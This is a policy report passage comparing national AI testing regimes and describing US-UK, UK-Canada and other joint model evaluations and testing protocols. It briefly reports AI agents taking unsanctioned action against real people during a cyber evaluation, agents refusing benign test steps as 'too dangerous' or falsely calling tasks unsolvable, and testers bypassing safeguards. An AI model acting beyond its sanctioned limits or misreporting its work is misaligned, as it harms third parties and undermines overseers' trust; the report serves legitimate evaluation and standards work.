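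A White House official said in early August that the voluntary framework for testing AI models was complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in an article for the legal site Lawfare whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Any institute that hopes to test an American model jointly with the US government's testing centre needs to know the answer.

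It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but the government used other powers the same month. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted organisations later in June, under pressure from the administration.

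Two think tanks with quite different politics have drawn similar conclusions. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a de facto system of preapproval. This seems a fair reading of what happened in June, though nobody outside the government and the companies can check how the finished framework works. A developer can decline the test but has to consider how the government might respond.

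### China's question banks and pass rates

China's requirements set much more precise numbers. The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but its introduction links it to the registration of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei were among the many organisations that helped draft it.

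The standard lists 31 types of risk. They include inciting people to subvert the state, promoting violence, discriminating by gender or age, revealing trade secrets and infringing privacy. A provider tests for them as follows:

- **Generated content.** The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. People check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software checks at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers have to be acceptable in each check.
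- **Questions to refuse.** The bank has at least 500 questions, and the provider tests at least 300. The model has to refuse at least 95% of them.
- **Questions to answer.** A second bank of the same minimum size covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of at least 300 questions.
- **Training data.** For each type of data, such as text or images, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% have to be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

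Only the 90% pass mark for generated content is in the main text. The question bank sizes, sample sizes and other pass marks for these tests are in an appendix marked "for reference", so another laboratory could probably comply with the main text using a different procedure.

Precise numbers also don't remove sampling error. If the pass mark is 90%, a service that would give acceptable answers to 89% of all possible questions should fail, but it would still pass about one time in six when tested on a random sample of 1,000 questions. Two laboratories could therefore disagree about a service close to the pass mark, even if their graders made no mistakes.

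None of the 31 categories mentions biological weapons or loss of control, although a broad one such as endangering national security could cover some questions about weapons. China addresses loss of control in separate guidelines, the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The gaps in the content standard therefore don't show that Chinese officials ignore these dangers. The standard may also be stricter on paper than in practice, since its American translators say it is unclear how enforceable the tougher measures are in such a competitive industry.

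### Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

The UK's AI Security Institute has more testing expertise than legal power. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter for the European Commission praised how it recruits experts from leading AI companies, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce. It relies on developers agreeing to let it test their models.

Japan also relies mainly on cooperation. Its 2025 AI law has no fines for developers that skip a safety test, and its AI Safety Institute publishes guidance on evaluation and red teaming. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, goes further by requiring developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify, assess and reduce the risks.

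Singapore has a voluntary governance framework for generative AI, which the World Internet Conference describes as policy guidance for government, industry and researchers. It has also tried to promote its approach abroad by proposing part 8 of the ISO/IEC testing series.

### One model under three regimes

Suppose an American company develops Heron, a general-purpose model that answers in English, French and Chinese and can write and run code. The company wants to release Heron in the United States and the EU and offer a chatbot based on it in China. Export controls or Chinese rules might well block the chatbot, but the example shows what would happen to the evidence from safety tests.

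The company first tests Heron's hacking ability itself. It gives the model 100 tasks, runs each one several times, and keeps the logs. It then asks the US government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. Officials run their classified benchmark, and the NSA director decides. The company's own results may help it predict the decision, but nothing published suggests they can replace the government's test.

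In Europe, the company can reuse its 100 tasks and the logs if its elicitation was good enough and it can show that the test was valid and reproducible. The American government's result is much harder to reuse. The code allows "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as a possible method, and a developer can redact what national security law requires it to. But the AI Office would learn little from a report without the tasks, the scoring or any sample answers. The company would probably need another external cyber test, using a method it could show to European officials.

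The company also has to cover the other three risks on the EU's list. The cyber tasks provide almost no evidence about whether Heron could help a novice produce a biological virus, manipulate people on a large scale or escape human control. The company needs new tests for these risks unless it has already run suitable ones for its own safety framework.

Little of this helps in China. The company can keep its testing software, its trained graders and perhaps some of its questions about violence or privacy. It still needs new question banks that meet the minimum for each type of risk and include all three languages, and it has to sample from them again. The training data check is also new, and an outside laboratory can't do it without access to the data.

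The three regimes may not test the same version of Heron. The EU's capability tests may need a version with its safeguards removed. China's 90% pass mark applies to what the model generates before any later processing, so an output filter can't improve the score. The US government hasn't made public which version it tests. Every report therefore needs to identify the exact version tested, because even a fully documented result for one version doesn't automatically apply to another.

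### Barriers to reusing a test

The most basic barrier is that countries define harm differently. The EU's cyber category includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for people who couldn't otherwise carry them out. The American benchmark covers "advanced" capabilities, and its threshold is secret. A model that helps beginners a lot but doesn't help experts might count as dangerous in Europe but not in the United States. The closest category in China's standard is content that breaks the law, which is a different question.

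Different pass marks are easier to deal with than different tests. If two governments accept the same test, each can apply its own pass mark to the score, just as two countries can measure drivers' alcohol levels in the same way and set different limits. This only works if the laboratory reports the score and its margin of error. If the report says only "pass", a country with a stricter pass mark can't tell whether the system meets it.

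External evaluators often get only limited access to the models they test, and access is less equal than the rules suggest. Under the EU's code, evaluators should get adequate access and time, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate. In Britain, access depends on an agreement with the developer. American export controls could also cut off a foreign institute's access to a model halfway through an evaluation.

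The US government has good reasons to keep a set of hacking tasks away from attackers, but a foreign laboratory can't repeat the test to check the results if it isn't allowed to see the tasks. The same problem applies to NIST's exclusive test data.

There are also too few qualified testers. The European Union briefing's reasons for postponing the rules include delays in designating conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that can officially check high-risk systems. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The code's exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator suggests that the drafters expected a shortage.

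The shortage probably extends well beyond Europe. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most were relatively well prepared institutionally but weaker in evaluation and verification. The assessment used only public information, so it may underrate a country that tests in secret.

Language is the last barrier, and it matters most directly under China's rules. A provider's question banks must cover every language its service supports, so a good result in English can't replace one in Chinese. The EU's Appendix 3 doesn't mention languages, so a developer could apparently test only in English and sell in all 24 official EU languages, unless it decides that external validity requires more.

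Some of these problems are much easier to solve than others. Without any change in the law, laboratories can report scores as well as verdicts, name the exact model version and translate their questions. Solving the problems of access and secrecy requires agreements between governments, which companies may also have to accept. The shortage of testers will take longer to fix because new testers need training.

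### What the differences cost

Nobody appears to have measured the total cost of these differences. The best available figures are official estimates for the EU's rules, which measure something slightly different.

The Commission estimated that its amendments to the AI Act would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to the European Union briefing. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from replacing the duty to ensure staff understand AI. Delaying the high-risk rules would account for €68 million to €204 million. The savings reach €429.5 million only at the top of that range, and at the bottom they would be about €290 million.

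These figures are forecasts of what companies would save under looser or later European rules. They don't show how much companies spend repeating tests that another country has already done. The Commission didn't carry out a separate impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical, and some stakeholders disagreed. The estimates give a rough idea of compliance costs, but they don't support the claim that a common international test would save hundreds of millions.

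Under these rules, companies that repeat tests must spend time grading answers and building question banks. China's three question tests require people to grade at least 1,600 answers in total. At three minutes per answer, that would take one person 80 hours, or two weeks of work. A company that sells a popular chatbot can easily do that much grading, although building the question banks would take longer.

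Repeating an uplift study is a much bigger burden than rerunning a benchmark. A second government that insisted on its own version of the laboratory study of novices in biology would need new participants and weeks more of laboratory time. International agreement on a few expensive tests could therefore save more than agreement on dozens of cheap benchmarks.

There is evidence of other costs, but no monetary estimate. Anthropic's models were unavailable for almost three weeks in June 2026, and the company and its customers presumably incurred losses. But the cause was an export restriction, which a shared testing standard might not have prevented.

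The broader claims about harm to business are mostly assertions. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that case-by-case interventions are creating major uncertainty. Stratfor warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. European business groups have complained about overlapping duties under the AI Act and product-specific rules. These claims are plausible, but an industry that wants fewer rules has a reason to emphasise the costs, and none includes a figure for duplicated tests.

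The harm to safety is even harder to estimate, and it may matter more. An expert who spends a month repeating a cyber evaluation can't spend it testing for loss of control, where the methods are much less developed. But the repetition is worthwhile if it finds a serious mistake in the first evaluation.

### The case for keeping some differences

Some testing rules differ because countries' laws serve different purposes. China's standard treats content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as a safety risk, and many democracies would regard a similar rule as censorship. European law gives weight to fundamental rights that other countries define differently. A single global list of harms would either be too vague to test against or force some countries to enforce values they reject.

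There is also a good scientific argument for variety, because nobody yet knows the best way to test frontier models. China has chosen fixed sample sizes and pass rates, while the EU leaves developers to justify their methods and keep up with the state of the art. If every country had adopted one approach in 2025, it would be much harder to find out whether another worked better.

A second method can catch errors in the first. For example, a government that had adopted the strictest scorer in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment as its standard might have concluded that nearly every answer was dangerous. By the same reasoning, the EU's code lists repeated runs under different conditions as evidence of internal validity.

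The main reply is that these benefits depend on somebody comparing the results. Two countries learn little from parallel experiments if they test different versions of a model and keep their methods secret. Under those conditions, European evaluators can't use even an excellent American benchmark to find mistakes in their own tests, nor can Americans use a European one. Much of the variety is also unintended. Differences in the number of attempts a model gets or the wording of a rubric may have nothing to do with national values.

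This reply is convincing about how to measure harms but not about which harms to choose. Countries can keep their own laws and pass marks while agreeing on how to identify a model version, record its settings, draw a sample and report uncertainty. They can also run one shared test and then add a different one of their own, which helps catch errors that the shared method might introduce into every country's results. The EU's code allows for this, since its signatories recognise the benefits of sharing evaluation methods and may be able to rely on international standards.

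Cyber capabilities look like the most promising place to start, because both the EU and the United States already treat them as a reason to test a model before release. The two sides would need a set of tasks that are not part of the classified benchmark and an assurance that American developers may share their models with European evaluators.

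## Setting up joint research between two countries

Governments that want to test AI models together usually begin by signing a memorandum of understanding, a short document that records what each side intends to do without legally binding either. The work that follows ranges from exchanging findings to testing a model before its developer releases it. More involved work, such as pre-release testing, can contribute more to a future standard, but it requires more money, trust and access, and one government or company can often stop it.

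### Forms of cooperation

| Form | What it needs | What it can give a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | A memorandum or regular meetings; security clearance for sensitive findings | Shared terms and early warnings about flawed tests |
| Exchanging staff | Salaries, vetting and confidentiality rules | People who know why the other laboratory made its choices |
| Sharing tools | An open licence and engineers to maintain the software; no access to models | One way of running tests and recording results |
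| Writing methods together | Staff time, and logs from models that are already available | A draft procedure that other laboratories can criticise |
| Funding research together | A budget, a way to choose projects, and contracts on who owns the results | Evidence on questions that one country might not pay to study alone |
| Coordinating evaluations | The same model version in both laboratories, and computing power | Evidence about whether a method works outside the laboratory that built it |
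| Testing an unreleased model together | The developer's consent, secure systems, staff at short notice and sometimes clearance | Experience with models that may be too capable for older tests |

Even sharing information can depend on contracts with companies. The US and UK institutes agreed in 2024 to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", according to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). If a developer's contract requires the UK institute to keep a finding confidential, it may be unable to share that finding with the US institute.

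Sharing tools is probably the form of joint research that achieves the most for the effort it takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in April 2024. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They didn't need an agreement with Britain to do so. Two laboratories that use the same software can read each other's logs, but sharing it doesn't make their scores comparable. A fault in the software could affect all of their results at once, which is a good reason to check important findings with another tool.

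Joint funding can involve more than two parties. The Alignment Project, a coalition that funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, had raised £27 million by February 2026 and was supporting 60 projects, according to UK AISI's blog. By contrast, memoranda between two governments often postpone decisions about funding. For example, the technology deal that the US and UK signed in 2025 doesn't commit either government to spend anything.

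### The United States and Britain

The American and British institutes have the most developed public partnership. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed the 2024 agreement, which took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluations, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The two governments also intended to work with others on international standards for safety testing.

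That autumn the institutes worked with Singapore to test Llama 3.1 405B, a publicly available model, in a pilot for the Network. They also tested two models that were not yet public.

#### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. (US AISI was the American centre's name at the time.) Both institutes followed the same steps:

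1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and looked for problems that might be holding the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and test environments to fix those problems.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a small number of bugs in the tasks and wrote the report.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes described a common approach to agent design, model settings and error bars, but each ran its own tests. MLex, a regulatory news service, put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), and described the testing as parallel.

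Outsiders can sometimes learn little from a joint test, as happened with biology. US AISI used questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical biology research. Without tools, Claude scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but withheld its findings, so nobody outside the institutes can tell whether the two methods gave similar results.

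#### OpenAI's o1

In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a second report, on OpenAI's o1. It covered the same areas as the first, except safeguards. This time both institutes published results on hacking, and their results supported different conclusions.

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text. o1 solved 45% of them in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which were private. Of the challenges that experts had rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best earlier model solved 90%. Both models solved 46% of the challenges at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. An official who read only the US results could conclude that o1 was clearly better at hacking than earlier models, but the UK results show no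 improvement.

Some of the difference could be chance. With 40 tasks, a score of 45% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The tasks were also different, and o1 had trouble using its tools, which the institutes tried to fix by changing their agent software. The published scores don't show how much each of these factors contributed. The institutes could have made this clearer by running each other's public challenges, without revealing anything secret.

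The American side also asked experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to read the logs. The experts gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model's performance might mean for real attacks. A testing institute can't easily replace their knowledge, and an agreement with a foreign partner doesn't automatically give the partner access to it.

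Both reports warn that their findings don't show whether a model is safe to release. Neither created a common benchmark. A standards committee would probably find the detailed description of how the institutes ran the tests most useful, including the exact model version, settings, number of attempts and uncertainty. UK AISI's blog lists no other joint model evaluation with the American institute until July 2026.

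#### A guide to reading the logs

In the meantime, staff from both institutes worked on a methods paper, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). It explains how to analyse the records an AI agent leaves behind, such as its messages, commands and the errors it runs into. It is only loosely a joint paper, since 12 of the 20 authors work at UK AISI and one at the American centre, then called CAISI. The others come from universities, RAND and other research groups.

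The seven steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, organise the logs, explore them, narrow the question, build an automated scanner, check it against human judgements and use the results. The paper works through an example that began with suspiciously low scores on Cybench. The researchers read some of the logs and found models refusing key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of these cases, because the models refused in many different ways.

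The researchers then asked a language model to sort the logs into four categories:

- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to solve the task;
- partial refusal, where it objects but makes meaningful progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without openly refusing;
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The automated grader matched the human labels 99% of the time. The researchers still had to widen the definition of indirect refusal, because some models gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable.

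If two countries adopted the same categories, they could report refusals separately from genuine failures. But the 99% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a researcher on the project provided the labels and the paper is unclear about whether GPT-5 or Sonnet 4 did the grading. Dubois and colleagues also list basic open questions, including how much a scanner's output varies between runs on the same logs.

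The guide is still a research method, and others are working on the same problem. A month later, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposed its own principles, which also start with choosing a goal, checking that the logs are complete and validating a rubric. The overlap suggests that a common procedure is achievable. In October, UK AISI released Transect, another open-source tool for following what an agent did.

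#### One set of results for Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI worked much more closely in July 2026, when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A week after the model's release, they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gives a single set of joint results.

On ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks based on real software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the previous best at hacking among models with downloadable weights, scored 24%. The institutes also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 steps and the whole attack once, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

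A single set of results is easier for officials to use, but it doesn't show whether the two laboratories would have reached the same answer separately. The assessment was also small. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The comparison with American models needed special access because the institutes tested those models with some safeguards switched off.

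#### Trade and access

The institutes' cooperation is also now tied to wider politics. In September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes the deal as strengthening and refocusing the institutes' partnership. The deal puts more emphasis on metrology, the science of measurement, and on developing standards for AI models, which would make the partnership more directly useful to standards bodies. In *American-British Trade and Technology Partnership*, Biskup and Markiewicz (2025) see shaping global AI standards as one of the two governments' joint goals.

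The United States and the United Kingdom tied their technology deal to progress on a separate trade agreement, as the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* shows. The United States suspended the technology deal in December 2025. British officials said the suspension followed American demands for concessions in unrelated areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios of the White House science office said the UK had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume, TRT World reported.

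The 2024 agreement didn't depend on the new deal, whose text leaves existing agreements unchanged. That may be one reason the institutes could keep publishing together in 2026. Other governments could also protect their testing work by keeping it in a separate memorandum.

A separate memorandum can't guarantee access to models, though. In September 2026, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, but until then it had little recourse beyond diplomacy and the developers' goodwill. A 17-day delay could take up most of the time available for a test that has to finish before a model's release.

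### Britain and Canada

The British and Canadian governments announced a partnership in May 2024, when Canada's institute was still being set up. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) includes plans for staff secondments and shared computing power. Britain also offered Canadian researchers part of its institute's priority access to a national computing facility for joint projects. This makes the announcement more concrete than most, because a partner can use computing power immediately.

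They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three priorities:

- The two countries will collaborate on interoperable standards and identify areas for future work on common international ones.
- They will share more information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. (The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.)
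- They will hold regular exchanges on AI capabilities, risks and testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Two countries' standards can differ and still be interoperable. Britain and Canada, for example, could each keep their own document, as long as a test that meets one gives the other country the evidence it needs. The announcement connects the aim of interoperability with "recognition", but it doesn't say whether the two governments would formally accept each other's test results. It also doesn't set a deadline or budget, or name a first test.

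The language on staff exchanges is weaker than in 2024, when the governments committed to measures that would make secondments easier. In 2026 they were still "exploring" exchanges. A few people may well have moved between the institutes since 2024, but the renewal mentions neither staff moves nor a published joint evaluation, so the partnership is harder to judge than the American one. A first joint test with a published protocol would show whether the governments are serious about standards.

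### Other pairs

Several other governments have announced partnerships. The table covers what they announced and not what they have since achieved.

| Countries | Date | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| UK and France | February 2024 | Research on AI safety with Inria, France's national institute for digital research |
| UK and Australia | May 2026 | Sharing information on capabilities and research findings, developing good testing practice, and possible staff exchanges |
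| UK and Japan | June 2026 | A broad technology partnership |
| UK and Germany | June 2026 | Sharing good practice in evaluation and aligning research priorities |
| France and Germany | July 2026 | Closer cooperation on AI safety and development |

The Australian agreement is the most specific about testing. Under the memorandum, the two institutes will track how AI systems could help with cyberattacks and develop international best practice for evaluations, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Japanese partnership is broader, also covering subjects such as space and biological threats. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan-UK Frontier Technology Partnership* (2026) describes it as building on earlier agreements about cyber security, semiconductors and digital technology. A broad partnership like this can create opportunities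 for testers, but officials have to divide their attention between testing and the other subjects it covers.

The EU AI Act further complicates agreements with EU countries. Germany can share research and expertise with Britain, but the Act gives powers over general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office. Germany's digital minister acknowledged this in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* and called the cooperation "open by design". If the two countries' institutes wanted European regulators to rely on a joint test, they would need to involve the AI Office early. The same applies to the Franco-German partnership. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) reports that some projects are under way and that the partnership is meant to complement EU and UN frameworks.

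Most of these pairs include Britain, which publicises its agreements unusually well. Institutes elsewhere may do more together than they announce, especially on security.

### Decisions to make at the start

Suppose the British and Canadian institutes want to find out whether a model refuses to help with a network break-in as reliably in French as in English. Canada works in both languages and has a strong AI research community, while UK AISI has more experience of testing frontier models. Even with these strengths, several things could go wrong before anyone runs a test.

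The institutes first need to agree on what they want to know and how each will use the answer. If Canada wants a safeguard test and Britain wants a capability test, they can share some prompts but will need two tests.

They then have to divide the work. If the British institute writes the whole test and the Canadian one only runs it, the project is quick and shows whether the instructions are clear, but Canada's experts may find out too late that a request sounds unnatural in French. If each institute designs its own half, they could get results that can't be compared, as happened with the hacking tests in the o1 report. It would usually be better to design the test together and then run it separately on the same version of the model, with each institute testing both languages. That costs more, so it makes sense to start with a few dozen prompts.

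Partners should agree on rules for publication before they have results to argue about, when agreement is easier. A government may have good reasons to keep a dangerous finding private, as UK AISI may have had when it withheld its biology results, so the partners should decide whether one of them can publish its own part if the other objects. They also need a rule for how much control the developer has over publication. US AISI and UK AISI shared their initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before the models were released. Sharing findings early gives a company a chance to point out errors, but if the company could also block publication, readers would have much less reason to trust a favourable result.

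Someone also needs the authority to stop a test. In 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its blog. In a joint test, agents running in one country could cause damage in the other. The partners need to know who can shut the test down at night, who must tell the people affected, and which government is responsible for any harm.

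Finally, either side might leave. Under the US-UK technology deal, a country withdraws by giving written notice, and cooperation ends 180 days later unless the two agree on another date. That is enough time to wind down a research programme, but the notice period helps less if a developer or government cuts off access in the middle of a two-week test. The remaining partner needs the right to keep using the prompts, code and logs it already has. The simplest way to secure that right is to publish the non-sensitive parts under an open licence from the start.

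### Two countries, the Network or a committee

The main advantage of working in pairs is speed. The US and UK institutes published their first joint model tests less than eight months after signing their agreement, and assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release. The Network, which started in November 2024, completed its first best practice guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By August 2026, ISO and IEC had worked on part 3 of their testing series for nearly four years without publishing it. A test report is much easier to produce than a standard, so this comparison somewhat overstates the pairs' advantage. Still, two institutes can try a method in a few weeks that a committee may not consider for years.

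Two countries can also share more sensitive material than a larger group can. Four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes alliance, so a report shared through the alliance's channels may never reach the other six. For tests of dangerous hacking or biological abilities, a small group with established security rules is probably the only realistic place to start. But the more a method depends on secret material, the harder it is to turn into an open standard.

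Access to models depends more on which countries are partners than on how many. American companies make many of the strongest models, and US officials can affect who tests them. A pair that includes the United States may get a model early, but even Britain can lose that access, as it did in September 2026. Two countries without early access can still work on publicly available models. Those are enough for developing a translation method or checking a grader, but they may not be enough to tell whether a test can measure the abilities of the newest models.

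Legitimacy is the main weakness of partnerships between two countries. Governments that had no part in designing a test have little reason to accept it, particularly if they suspect it favours another country's companies. The Network has broader support, but China isn't a member. Formal committees are slower, but they give each participating country's standards body a vote and a chance to object.

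Critics also worry that pairs of countries will create rival methods. Britain and America might agree on one way to grade an agent, France and Germany on another, and a developer would then have to run both. Once an institute has trained its staff and collected years of results with one method, it has a strong incentive to defend that method. Biskup and Markiewicz, writing about the 2025 US-UK deals for a Polish research institute, also warn that an American-British technology bloc could limit the EU's influence.

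Supporters can reply that two countries can try a method first and then open it to others. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records governments' interest in exchanging or jointly creating evaluations. According to NIST, the Network's Llama pilot was small enough for technical experts from the US, the UK and Singapore to meet every week. Inspect spread in this way. UK AISI built it, US AISI adapted Cybench to run on it for the o1 test, and other institutes now use it.

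Other countries can use a pair's software more easily than its test tasks. Anyone can download Inspect, but other countries can't examine UK AISI's 32 private hacking challenges or its unpublished biology results. Two countries working together can avoid much of this problem by publishing their protocol and a few sample tasks, even if most of the test must stay secret. They should also invite a third laboratory before they settle the rubric, because later changes would make their earlier results hard to compare with new ones.

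## Writing a test that another country can repeat

Published papers often don't give enough detail for another laboratory to repeat a test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe how two papers can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Readers often can't tell whether the cause was the software around the model, its settings, the choice of questions or the version of the scorer.

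Two documents explain how to avoid this. The draft NIST AI 800-2 covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's July 2026 guidance builds on the draft and is meant for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses. It covers capability elicitation in more detail and assumes that evaluators are using an existing test.

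### Deciding what the test is for

Suppose the British and Canadian institutes have access to a new model and need to decide whether to run a full hacking evaluation, in which the model spends several days attacking a simulated company network. That is expensive, so they start with a cheap automated test. They agree to run the full evaluation if the model's knowledge of how to break into networks exceeds that of working security analysts.

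Starting by writing down the decision settles many later choices. The Network lists comparing models and assessing the risk of cyber misuse as possible purposes, and these call for different tests. A comparison needs questions that some models get wrong, while a risk assessment needs questions that a real attacker would have to answer, even if every model gets them right. If the institutes skip this step, they will probably notice only at the end, when they have a score and can't agree whether it is high.

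The institutes should also decide in advance what to do if the result is unclear. The Network considers preregistration best practice, which means agreeing on the experiments and even a draft report before work on the model begins. This stops either government from moving the threshold after seeing the score. It also takes time, and models often arrive at short notice, so it seems worth preparing a template that the institutes can reuse.

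### Defining what to measure

"Hacking ability" is too broad to test. The institutes could instead measure whether the model can explain, without using tools, the steps needed to break into a typical company network. That definition leaves out writing malicious software and avoiding detection, and the institutes should state this in their report.

A narrow definition is easier for another country to apply, but it supports a narrower claim. The Network also advises evaluators to measure the parts of an ability separately. Here, those parts could be finding weak points and moving from one computer to the next.

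One sign of a bad definition is that scores depend on something irrelevant. If a model does much worse on every question with a long introduction, whatever the subject, the test is partly measuring the model's ability to read long texts.

### Choosing and inspecting a benchmark

The quickest option is to use a public benchmark. According to AISI, a companion project to its Inspect software offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. A second laboratory can run the same code, and earlier results help both laboratories check that their set-ups work.

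The main disadvantage of public questions is contamination, since developers may have trained the model on them. One warning sign is a much higscore on the public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's platform with exclusive test data will start with models that process images as well as text, so it won't solve this problem for hacking tests yet.

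Before adopting a benchmark, staff from both institutes should read a good number of the questions and check four things:

- **Relevance.** A quiz about network break-ins is only a proxy for carrying one out. NIST wants evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures their target directly or serves as a proxy, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.
- **Difficulty.** If the best models all score 98%, the benchmark can't separate them. If they all score 2%, it can't either.
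- **Answers.** An answer key can be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. They made AI agents look overconfident when the agents had in fact solved the task. If several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, the key needs checking.
- **Baseline.** A score of 80% means little without something to compare it with, such as the scores of human experts on the same questions. The experts' average also has a margin of error, especially if only a few people took the test.

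Suppose the institutes find a public benchmark of 400 questions with short written answers, on which security analysts average 75%.

### Fixing the protocol

The institutes then have to decide what every laboratory must do the same way. The Network treats grading by evaluators differently from the way models produce answers.

Evaluators should grade every model the same way, because a different grader can change the score even when the answers are the same. A rule-based grader, such as one that looks for an exact answer, is consistent but can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. A language model can handle varied wording, but evaluators need to check a sample of its grades against human judgements. The Network also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to favour testing abilities that are easy for a machine to score.

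Prompts are different because the right choice depends on the test's purpose. Using a single fixed prompt shows how well that prompt works with each model, but it can be misleading if the institutes want to know what each model can do. One model might answer well after a one-line instruction, while another needs an example of the answer format. A low score for the second model could then just mean that the prompt didn't suit it. Since the British and Canadian institutes are assessing a risk, they should adjust the prompt for each model. To keep this fair, they could allow the same number of attempts to improve the prompt for every model.

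Several settings also need a decision and a written reason:

- *Reasoning effort* is how much a model reasons before it answers. Higher effort usually improves scores and costs more, though the benefit varies by subject. The highest setting suits a test of what a determined attacker could get from the model, and the default suits a test of ordinary use. If the two laboratories used different settings by mistake, the amounts of text the model generated will probably differ a lot.
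- *Temperature* controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. Even at zero, answers can vary because of the way the provider processes requests in batches, so a second laboratory should expect similar scores and not identical transcripts.
- *The serving provider* is the company or laboratory whose computers run the model. Running it in-house gives an institute more control, but a configuration error can weaken the model. A commercial provider can do the same by changing its own set-up.
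- *Safeguards* should normally be off, since this is a capability test. If the institutes can only get a version with safeguards, they need to record any attempts to bypass them and how well those worked.
- *The number of attempts* changes what a score means. A model that solves a task in 20% of its attempts scores 20% if evaluators average them. It will solve the same task at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. The first figure is better for judging reliability, and the second for an attacker who can keep trying.

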